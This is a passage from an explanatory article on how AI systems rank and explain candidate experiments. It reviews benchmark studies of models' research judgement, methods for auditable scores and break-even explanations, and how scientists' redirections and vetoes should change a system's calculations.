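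The preference model could read each version's plan and code, along with the scores of earlier solutions. It used the same open model that wrote the candidates, Qwen3.6-27B, so any improvement came from the selection step, not a stronger model. Each method had 24 hours on one chip per task and repeated each of the 20 tasks ten times. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst score any agent had obtained and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark appeared.

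| How the agent picked the next version | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Preference model, reading only | 0.711 |
| Preference model with pilot runs | 0.729 |
| Run all 15 and keep the best on validation data | 0.748 |

The last row is a ceiling that no real agent could reach, because it counts only the version the agent keeps against its budget. Reading alone closed about 40% of the gap between random choice and that ceiling, and pilot runs closed about 70%. Both methods reached the unguided agent's final score in roughly 15 hours instead of 24. The advantage is easy to miss in a single run, because a guided run beat an unguided one on a randomly chosen task only about 59% of the time. The 95% intervals only just exclude 50%.

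Foster and colleagues ask language models to rank candidates because the models were unreliable at predicting scores in early trials. Ranking is easier because errors that affect all the candidates equally cancel out. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models had difficulty predicting scores. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the earlier results in the same run. The best models have closed only about half the gap between the error from always predicting the last score and the minimum error that random variation allows.

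The drawback of this approach is that a ranking doesn't show how much better the first candidate is than the second, or whether either is worth running. Without that information, nobody can calculate the expected value of sample information (EVSI), subtract a cost or apply a stopping rule. AIRA-dojo didn't need these calculations, because it was always going to run one of the 15 and would stop after 24 hours. The company in the running example could decide to run nothing, so it needs to estimate how much each experiment is worth.

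#### Pilot runs

For the pilot runs, an agent had five minutes to test cut-down versions of the candidates, for example with less training data or fewer passes through it. The preference model read the findings before choosing. The pilots counted toward the same 24-hour limit, so the agent that used them fell behind the others at first, but it later overtook them.

Tests on 1,000 pairs of past solutions measured how much a pilot adds. The preference model had to pick the solution in each pair that led to the better result, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

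| What the preference model had to go on | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Reading only, one model | 65–67% |
| Reading only, three models and an arbiter | 69% |
| Pilot runs of up to 5 minutes | 79% |
| Pilot runs of up to 30 minutes | 83% |
| Pilot runs of up to 4 hours | 84% |

The first five minutes of running the experiment added more than the opinions of two extra models did, and the last three and a half hours added almost nothing. All these percentages are higher than they would be on an ordinary list because the pairs exclude near-ties. Among the shortcuts, pilots on the full data were more reliable than pilots on a sample, and removing part of the training procedure could make a good candidate look bad if it depended on that part.

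A pilot is worth running because a cheap result can change the decision about an expensive experiment, which is also why the company would run its assay before a $12,000 knockout. Pilots also partly protect against the optimizer's curse, because they add evidence about each candidate instead of another opinion. But longer lists did help in the tests on past solutions. The more candidates the preference model had to choose from, the further its choice scored above their average. These were real scores rather than estimates, so the model had enough skill to benefit from the extra options.

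### Choosing among its own proposals

In both of those studies, people set the problem and a program could score the answer. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) instead gave models a paper and let them decide which research questions were worth asking. Six models read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, recent enough that few follow-up studies existed. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team of four copies, in which two drafted experiments, one criticized them and one made the final list.

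Each list had five small experiments. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. It then ranked the five by how worthwhile it judged them. One model's provider refused a request, which left 83 lists and 415 experiments. A separate agent attempted all 415, whatever their rank, and completed 412. Attempting every experiment is the most useful feature of the design, because a laboratory that runs only its top choices can't learn how the others would have turned out.

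Three language models then audited the results and ranked each list by the value of the evidence. They judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers wouldn't have thought of.

The agent's top choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. That was only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the agent had written down first (95% interval for the difference: −8 to 15). The top choice was also sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick.

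The agents seem to have ranked experiments largely in the order they wrote them. They made their first-written experiment their first choice 47% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if order didn't matter. They also tended to write the obvious experiments first. Of the experiments written first, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The agents also favoured experiments that were likely to succeed. Their first choice passed its threshold 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choice.

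The auditors also tended to prefer obvious experiments and those that had passed, mostly because a pass gave clearer evidence. So part of the 38% may reflect a preference that the agents and auditors share. A laboratory can test its own system's ranking by shuffling the list and asking a fresh copy of the model to rank it. If the new ranking follows the shuffled order, the original involved little judgement.

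#### The forecasts

The agents' forecasts were better than their rankings. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. Giving every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents' error was about 20% lower.

However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five descriptions. The agent had also searched the literature and could read the paper's code, yet its advantage was only 0.006, well within the margin of error. This may be partly because each description had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so it may have contained most of what the agent knew. Averaging the forecasts of all six models, which a laboratory could easily do, gave 0.179, better than the agents' own forecasts.

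Predicting whether an experiment will pass is also different from predicting how much it will teach. Four agents proposed nearly the same test of whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis, but only three experiments passed, because three agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and the fourth had set it at 8. Across the study, half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. A system that ranks experiments by their chance of passing will therefore undervalue those that could rule something out, and it can improve its record just by lowering its thresholds.

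The models also differed in what they proposed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, but their sound experiments passed only 25% of the time because these models set stricter tests. Sound experiments from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which stayed closer to the papers, passed 52% of the time. Ranking the models by pass rate would therefore favor the pair that proposed fewer non-obvious experiments.

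Using several models doesn't guarantee variety. For one paper, all eight lists from the four larger models began with the same experiment. Teams cost $23.93 a list instead of $15.31, including the cost of running the experiments. They produced on average 0.71 more sound, valuable and new experiments out of five, but that increase could be due to chance.

The main limitation is that every judgement of quality came from a language model, and two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. The auditors did catch eight of ten defects that another model had planted, with no false alarms. Their agreement was moderate on research value but poor on whether an experiment had followed its plan. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run regardless of how they ranked them, so they had little reason to rank carefully and might do better with a real budget at stake.

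### Agreeing with experts

Using human judges instead also creates problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, tests whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

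At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Transcripts of their discussions suggest that 23% of disagreements arose from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

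Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference on 60% of them. Most other models were close to 50%.

The human figure of 77% is an estimate, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues instead drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, they found 83% agreement. Both figures apply to pairs chosen because somebody had a strong opinion about them, so they overstate how often researchers would agree about an ordinary list. With 92 pairs, each model's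 score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. A laboratory that uses a model to compare proposals should at least show it each pair in both orders and average the answers.

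Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so there are no results to show whether a model that disagreed with the researchers was wrong or had identified something they missed.

### What happens when someone runs the idea

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts' ratings of a research idea predict its results. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for research on language models, and gave higher scores to those from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, than to those written by people. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within the topics they knew. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

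| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure. Human ideas scored higher afterwards, but with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, that difference could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that scores fell more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, a difference that was statistically significant on all four measures.

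Harsher reviewing can't explain it, because the same reviewers judged both groups. Careless work on the AI's ideas is also unlikely, since reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and for keeping to the original idea. The researchers received their ideas at random instead of picking the highest-rated ones, so this wasn't an optimizer's curse on the reviewers' scores either. The reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas in particular, perhaps because those ideas sounded more promising than they proved to be under practical constraints.

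A laboratory that ranked these ideas by their first scores would have put mostly AI proposals at the top of its list and been disappointed by the results. The shrinkage formula from the previous section can help if the laboratory uses a separate average for each source. An AI idea's effectiveness score would then shrink towards 4.13 and a human idea's towards 4.78. Si and colleagues also found that scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, so the formula would move each score most of the way to its average. The study tested a 2024 model, so its exact numbers shouldn't be applied to a current one. A laboratory needs its own record of how proposals from each source turned out.

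### Why the findings differ

The studies measured different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the human experts on four TasteVal tasks but did no better than chance on TASTE.

| Study | What the model had to do | Results it saw before choosing | What counted as a good choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Plan a series of experiments on a set problem | All its earlier ones | A high score on hidden data, reached quickly |
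| Foster and colleagues | Pick one of 15 changes to a program | Earlier solutions, sometimes pilots | A high final score |
| Kanke | Rank five of its own ideas | Only those in the published paper | The auditors' opinion of the results |
| Baig and colleagues | Compare two proposals | None | The opinion of an experienced researcher |

Differences in feedback probably explain much of the pattern. In TasteVal, a poor choice wastes an hour or two and then shows up in the score, so the model can drop the idea and try another. It can succeed with mediocre first guesses if it learns quickly from them. In rTaste, by contrast, an agent had to rank its ideas once, before seeing results from any of them.

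The options also differed in how much they varied in value. A random change to a program may break it, so avoiding bad candidates is valuable and fairly easy. The five ideas on an rTaste list came from the same agent, which had already discarded the ideas it thought were poor. When the remaining options are similar in value, even a good judge will have trouble picking the best one, and a wrong pick does little harm.

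In Si and colleagues' study, the experts' early opinions predicted the results poorly, so a model could match expert opinion perfectly and still choose badly. A low score on TASTE is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than a low score on TasteVal would be. But many important questions can't be scored quickly, and it is hard to trust a model with those decisions if it can't predict what experienced people would think.

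In most of these tests, the models also chose experiments by overall impression. None of the four studies in the table calculated expected information gain from the models' probabilities, a method that led to more informative choices in the Edison Scientific study. None of them used a physical laboratory, where experiments take days and use up materials. The Chalmers yeast system did run physical experiments, but only the ones it had chosen, so we can't tell from its results whether it chose well.

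### What laboratories delegate

AI companies have the most experience with these systems, and they still seem to leave the larger choices to people. In May 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a risk report on agents inside four leading AI laboratories. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that any of the four laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

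Later accounts from the companies describe much more delegation, but mainly of work other than choosing experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active researcher were at their highest since records began in January 2025. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system.

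OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. That is weak evidence by itself, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. Stronger evidence comes from the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. More than half of these needed at least one human intervention, so people were still redirecting the work after choosing it.

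The most recent evidence is second-hand, from a summary by the website Globaia of METR's study of Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed roughly 80% of that speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty. AI contributed mainly by assisting researchers. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although some researchers saw early signs of this.

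## Explaining the recommendation

A scientist often knows things that a ranking doesn't take into account, for example that the last few knockouts went badly. A useful explanation shows which number this knowledge affects and whether correcting that number would change the choice.

### What to include

To decide whether to accept a ranking of experiments, a scientist needs to know which rival hypotheses the top experiment would distinguish and what result to expect under each. The scientist also needs to know what the result would be worth, what the experiment would cost, which experiment ranked second, and what would change the order. The explanation should give both a best estimate and a range for the value and the cost.

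Suppose the company's records show that its knockouts give the right answer 90–97% of the time and cost between $6,000 and $11,000. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $500 to the launch decision, so the expected value of sample information (EVSI) lies between $15,000 and $18,500. A recommendation could then read:

> I recommend running the knockout (B) next. It tests whether the gene causes the resistance (now 50% likely) or something else does, probably a second gene. The resistance should disappear in 95 of 100 tests if the gene is responsible and in 5 of 100 if it isn't. If the resistance stays, I recommend against launching. The result is worth about $17,500 (range $15,000–$18,500) and the test costs about $8,000 ($6,000–$11,000), for a net value of $9,500. The quick assay (A) is the second-best option, with a net value of $4,000. It would be the better choice if you think the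 knockout is right less than 84% of the time or will cost more than $13,500.

### Break-even statements

The last sentence of that recommendation gives two break-even points, which are the values at which the order would change. If the knockout is right with probability q, and q is above 0.6, then

net value of B = $50,000 × q − $38,000

The knockout's net value is $9,500 at 95% and falls to $4,000, the same as the assay's, at 84%. At 80% it is only $2,000, so the company should run the assay instead. Below 76%, the knockout costs more than it is worth.

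This is easier to check than "B: score 9,500, confidence 85%". The 85% could be the chance that H is true, that the knockout will work, or that B is the best choice. Even if scientists knew which, they couldn't easily combine it with what they know about knockouts. If they are given the break-even point of 84%, a scientist who remembers that four of the last 20 knockouts gave the wrong answer can object that 80% is too low. A colleague who would have said 90% instead of 95% has no reason to object, because the choice would be the same.

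Break-even points also show which disagreements don't matter. The knockout has a positive net value when the probability of H is between about 0.17 and 0.73, and it beats the assay throughout that range. Two scientists who put H at 0.3 and 0.7 should therefore still choose the same experiment.

Each break-even point comes from changing one number and holding the rest fixed, which can mislead. The knockout would still be ahead if its accuracy fell to 90% or its cost rose to $11,000, but both changes together would reduce its net value to $4,000, a tie with the assay. The 84% figure also assumes that the assay is right 70% of the time. Because the knockout costs $7,000 more, it needs to be 14 percentage points more accurate than the assay to match its net value. If one problem, such as a contaminated cell line, could affect both tests, the system should recalculate their net values with both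 accuracies lowered.

### Uncertainty that an experiment can remove

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that somebody could find out, such as whether H is true. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that would remain even if we knew it, such as the scatter between repeated runs. Expected information gain (EIG) measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty about a result, and is calculated by subtracting the aleatoric part, the noise, from the total uncertainty. The uncertainty about the instrument reading (C) is therefore all aleatoric.

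Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to experiment, because no result can remove the other kind, noise. But the two can look identical on a chart. In the earlier yield example, the forecast at 60°C was 52 ± 10 because nobody had run the process near that temperature, so the laboratory would learn a lot from a run there. If it had already run the process 50 times at 60°C and the yields still scattered by 10 points, the forecast for the next run would also be about 52 ± 10, but the laboratory would learn almost nothing from another run. Noise still matters for deciding how many replicates to run, or whether a process is reliable enough to use.

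Young (2026) shows in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data would remove epistemic uncertainty depends on which data, although textbooks often define it as the part that more data would remove. In Young's example, a hidden coin has landed heads or tails. Measurements at one place are random whichever way it landed, while one measurement at another place reveals how it landed. A million measurements at the first place would leave all the uncertainty about the coin, although none of it is aleatoric. Likewise, the company could repeat its survival test forever without learning anything about H. A recommendation should therefore state whether more of the same data would help or whether the laboratory needs a different kind of experiment.

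Young also found a problem with a common way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, which is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. In one experiment, the disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed the same. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing left to learn.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model, as the earlier example of the room's humidity showed and as *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends replacing the two labels with measures based on a particular decision and its losses. EVSI is one such measure, but the labels are still a quick way to tell a scientist whether an experiment could help.

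Experts also confuse uncertainty about an average with the spread of individual results. If single runs scatter by 10 points, the average of 100 runs is accurate to about 1 point, but the next run could easily be 10 points away from it. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues showed findings to medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Those who saw only the uncertainty about the average tended to overestimate how well treatments worked. Showing the spread as well made their judgements more accurate, so a recommendation should include both.

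### MECHVAR, a score that scientists can audit

EIG gives each experiment a single number, which doesn't show which rivals the experiment would separate. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, a paper from October, describes a score that does. Each hypothesis h has a current probability pₕ and predicts a result mₕ. The score is the variance of those predictions, weighted by the probabilities:

score = Σₕ pₕ (mₕ − μ)², where μ = Σₕ pₕ mₕ

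An experiment scores highly when plausible hypotheses predict very different results. The same score is also a sum over pairs of hypotheses:

score = Σ pₕ pₖ (mₕ − mₖ)², counting each pair h, k once

Suppose the company measures the fraction of cells that survive the drug after the knockout. It expects 0.2 if H is true and 0.8 if the second gene is responsible, and it guesses 0.5 if the cause is something else.

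| Pair | Product of probabilities | Squared difference | Contribution | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and the second gene | 0.5 × 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.0810 | 95% |
| H and something else | 0.5 × 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0023 | 3% |
| The second gene and something else | 0.45 × 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0020 | 2% |

With the score broken down by rival, a scientist can see that the knockout is almost entirely a test of H against the second gene, which a single total would not show. If they know that this cell line lacks the second gene, they can remove that rival and rescale the other probabilities, and the score falls by 91%.

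The MECHVAR score is closely related to a criterion that the statisticians George Box and William Hill published in 1967. Their criterion takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of each pair of hypotheses, multiplies it by both hypotheses' probabilities, and adds up the results. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is (mₕ − mₖ)² / 2σ². Box and Hill count each pair in both directions, which cancels the 2, so their criterion equals the MECHVAR score divided by σ². If σ is the same for every hypothesis and experiment, both methods give the same ranking. EIG gives nearly the same ranking when the differences between predictions are small compared with the noise.

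Guo tested the score on synthetic problems with five hypotheses, ten experiments and a budget of four. A second test used a program that classifies handwritten digits, with planted shortcuts it could use instead of the digit's shape. The task was to identify which of six mechanisms was at work. Confirmation-first selection picks the experiment that best separates the leading hypothesis from the average of its rivals. Score-greedy selection picks the experiment with the highest expected classification accuracy.

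| Selection method | Correct after four experiments, inaccurate forecasts | Correct after four experiments, triple the assumed noise | Correct after one experiment, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.3% | 73.8% | 82.9% |
| Score-greedy | – | – | 62.0% |
| Confirmation-first | 91.1% | 92.1% | 80.7% |
| EIG | 94.1% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| MECHVAR | 94.3% | 94.7% | 88.7% |

Score-greedy selection did worse than random choice because an experiment can produce a good score without showing what caused it. MECHVAR beat confirmation-first selection in all three columns. The differences between MECHVAR and EIG could be due to chance, including on the digits when Guo compared the two over all budgets. The main reason to prefer MECHVAR to EIG is therefore its breakdown into pairs. MECHVAR is also thousands of times faster to calculate for large lists.

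MECHVAR is not equivalent to Box and Hill's criterion when noise differs between experiments. Suppose the company could measure survival with a scatter of either 10 or 60 percentage points. The predictions are the same, so MECHVAR gives both versions the same score, while Box and Hill's criterion scores the precise version 36 times higher. In Guo's simulations, each method chose one of ten experiments, and their choices matched 81% of the time when noise levels varied slightly but only 26% of the time when they varied a lot. A laboratory comparing different kinds of assay should use Box and Hill's full criterion, which is also a sum over pairs and so can be audited in the same way. Neither score includes cost or allows for a missing hypothesis.

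### ShapleyBO, which explains a proposed setting

In Bayesian optimization, scientists usually ask why the program proposed a particular combination of settings. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration For Exosuit Personalization* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2025) presents ShapleyBO, a method that answers this question by dividing the proposal's score among the settings. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players according to what each one adds.

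Suppose a program proposes a temperature and a pH with a score of 70, when the average score over all settings is 50. Fixing only the temperature at its proposed value would give an average of 62, and fixing only the pH would give 54. The temperature adds 12 points if we fix it first and 16 if we fix it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 14. The pH adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6. The two values add up to the 20 points by which the proposal's score exceeds the average.

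Some acquisition functions are simple sums, such as

score = predicted yield + λ × uncertainty

The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of its terms' Shapley values, so the program can also split each setting's share into a part from the predicted yield and a part from the uncertainty. If 11 of the temperature's 14 points came from uncertainty, the program would be proposing that temperature mainly because it has little data there. A scientist who had run the process at that temperature for years could supply the old results instead of running the experiment. Rodemann and colleagues also use a version of the score that penalizes noise, which separates each setting's epistemic uncertainty (from lack of data) from its aleatoric uncertainty (from noise).

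One test of ShapleyBO used data from 15 people who had worn a back exosuit, a soft robotic garment that helps with lifting. The program had to find how much help each person preferred when lifting and when lowering. A second optimization program, which started with 90 data points instead of 3, simulated a human partner. The partner replaced a proposal when its Shapley values differed too much from the partner's own. On average, this team did best for all 15 people, and its lead was statistically significant for ten. It beat the optimizer alone, the simulated human alone, and teams in which the partner intervened on a fixed schedule or based on the proposed settings instead of their Shapley values.

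This is evidence that Shapley values contain useful information about when to intervene, but not that people can use them, because the simulated partner applied a formula without having to interpret a chart. An earlier version of the paper, *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), reports that when the simulated human started with far less knowledge, every team did worse than the optimizer alone. According to CISPA, the German research centre where Rodemann works, studies with real users come next.

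### Is the stated reason the real one?

MECHVAR and ShapleyBO explain a ranking using the same numbers that produced it. A language model that ranks experiments by overall impression can also write a reason, but that reason may have had little to do with the ranking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses a standard distinction between a plausible explanation, which convinces people, and a faithful one, which accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) summarizes earlier studies that found irrelevant cues can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning.

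Nobody can check faithfulness just by reading the explanation, but changing the input helps. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model judging a worker who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The tester adds the word "secretly" and checks whether the judgement changes and whether the new explanation mentions the secrecy. A laboratory can do much the same with a ranking:

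1. **Change the factor the model cited.** If the model put the knockout first because it is 95% accurate, change that to 75% and ask a fresh copy to rank the list again. The knockout's net value would then be −$500, so it should no longer come first. If it does, its accuracy probably wasn't the real reason.
2. **Change something that shouldn't matter**, such as the name of the person who proposed the experiment. If the ranking changes, the model is using a factor that it didn't mention.
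3. **Repeat the unchanged request several times.** This shows how much the ranking varies by chance.

The results need careful scoring. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a measure that, applied to rankings, would be

score = 1 − (changes that altered the ranking but went unmentioned) / (all changes tried)

If only four of 100 changes altered the ranking, a model could mention none of those four and still score 96%. The laboratory should also report how often the model mentioned the changes that altered the ranking.

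A model's break-even statements need a separate test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical questions, points out that giving a sound reason for an answer and knowing what would change it are different abilities. If the model's explanation puts the change in ranking at 84% accuracy, the laboratory can ask it to rank the experiments with the accuracy set to 80% and then 88%. Passing these tests makes an explanation more credible but doesn't prove it faithful, because the tests examine only the model's behaviour. It is safer to let a formula produce the ranking, use the language model only to put the result into words, and check every number in the text against the calculation.

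### Which formats people understand

Words such as "likely" and "rare" express probabilities poorly. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its frequency at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 language models and found that they interpret such words largely as people do, but this doesn't solve the problem, because people differ in how they read the same word.

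Some scientists worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Average trust in the number was rated 4.52 when uncertainty wasn't mentioned, 4.31 when people saw a numerical range, and 3.51 when they were told only that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The drop for the range could be due to chance. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results among 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while a vague statement lowered both.

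However, people often can't tell whether a range is wide. In a second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Giving the break-even point next to the range should help. If the break-even point is 84%, for example, a scientist can see that all of the range 90–97% is above it.

Counts such as "95 of 100 tests" are usually easier to understand than percentages, according to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones. In a randomized trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, counts worked well for a single test, but odds were clearer for several tests in a row. For example, the company's odds on H start at 1 to 1. A positive assay multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, and a positive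 knockout multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. If the tests' errors are independent, two positives give odds of about 44 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

### Explanations that persuade without helping

Even a clear explanation can make decisions worse by leading people to trust bad advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation, and across the explanation groups the increase was at least as large for wrong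 predictions as for right ones.

Other studies also found little benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were more confident with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone, but no more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change people's confidence or how much they thought they relied on the AI. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked eye movements and found that explanations drew users' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to check.

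*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share who overruled wrong advice stayed about the same, at 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations can therefore help when the AI is usually right, but these did not help people spot its mistakes.

Experience with AI may help people resist wrong suggestions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who disagreed with a wrong AI suggestion and then read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 73.3% of the time if they had no experience with AI, and 36.9% if they had some. A scientist choosing an $8,000 experiment also has more time and knowledge than someone making 20 quick guesses about strangers, so explanations may be more useful in a laboratory. Break-even statements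 seem especially promising because scientists can compare a number with what they already know, but these studies didn't test them.

To test whether explanations help, a laboratory can plant a few bad recommendations, after warning the scientists that some will be wrong, and count how many they reject with and without the explanation. One bad recommendation could be a knockout that the laboratory's own records show is right only 75% of the time. If the explanation makes scientists accept more of the bad recommendations as well as more of the good ones, the laboratory should rewrite it or leave it out. This test is better than asking scientists whether they like the explanations. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of 210 people, the versions of an AI assistant that led to the best decisions felt the least smooth to use, and people rated as smoothest the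 version whose suggestions they accepted almost automatically.

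## Taking redirection from scientists

A scientist who reads a recommendation may want the system to run a different experiment. She may give a fact, a new goal or a new constraint as her reason, or she may give an instruction without a reason. The system needs to tell these apart because each one changes a different part of the calculation.

### Four kinds of redirection

Before anyone redirects it, the system in the running example ranks the knockout (B) first, with a net value of $9,500, and the quick assay (A) second, with $4,000. The table shows four ways a scientist might change this ranking.

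| What the scientist tells the system | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A related gene will mask the knockout | B's outcome forecast: accuracy falls from 95% to 75% | B's net value falls to −$500, so A comes first |
| We are starting a project to block the transporter | D's payoff: the answer now affects a decision | D's net value rises from −$2,000 to $48,000, so D comes first |
| Our knockout technician is away for three weeks | B's cost: three weeks' delay at $2,000 a week | B's net value falls to $3,500, so A comes first |
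| Don't run the knockout | The list of candidates | A comes first, and no other number changes |

Masking happens when a related gene takes over the work of the disabled one, so the cells stay resistant even though H is true. If this cuts the knockout's accuracy to 75%, its expected value of sample information (EVSI) falls to $7,500, which is $500 less than the knockout costs. A more careful system would change only the forecast that masking affects. If the chance of a positive result fell to 55% when H is true and stayed at 5% when H is false, the average accuracy would still be 75%, but the net value would be −$2,500 instead of −$500, and the assay comes first in both cases.

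The scientist may be unsure about the masking. The assay becomes a better choice than the knockout if the chance of masking is above 55%, because the knockout's accuracy then drops below 84%. The system can therefore ask her whether masking is clearly more likely than not. It should also look for new candidate experiments that the possible masking suggests, such as disabling both genes.

A new goal changes payoffs but not probabilities. As calculated earlier, the transporter test (D) is worth $50,000 to a company developing a drug that blocks the transporter. If the company still plans to launch its first programme, the knockout keeps its value and the laboratory can run both experiments. If the new project replaces the launch, the knockout and the assay become worthless.

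One message can contain several redirections. "Skip the knockout, the related gene will mask it" contains both a veto and a factual claim, and the system should record them separately. If later data show that no masking occurs, the system should raise its forecast for the knockout again but keep the veto until the scientist lifts it.

### A veto is not a result

When a scientist vetoes a test of H, the system should not change the probability of H. If a program instead assumed that scientists are twice as likely to veto a test of a false hypothesis as a test of a true one, one veto would lower the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.33. Launching would then have an expected value of about −$6,700, so the program would advise against it before anyone had run an experiment.

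A second veto would lower the probability to 0.2. The assay would then be worthless too, because even a positive result would raise the probability only to 0.37, below the break-even point of 0.40. The program would therefore abandon the whole project, even though the scientist may have vetoed both experiments only because the incubator was full.

A scientist's veto is evidence about the value of running that experiment in that laboratory at that time. The system can ask for a reason, but it should comply whether or not it gets one. It should also ask what the veto covers, since the scientist might mean this knockout, all knockouts, or only knockouts this month.

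### Choosing from a short list

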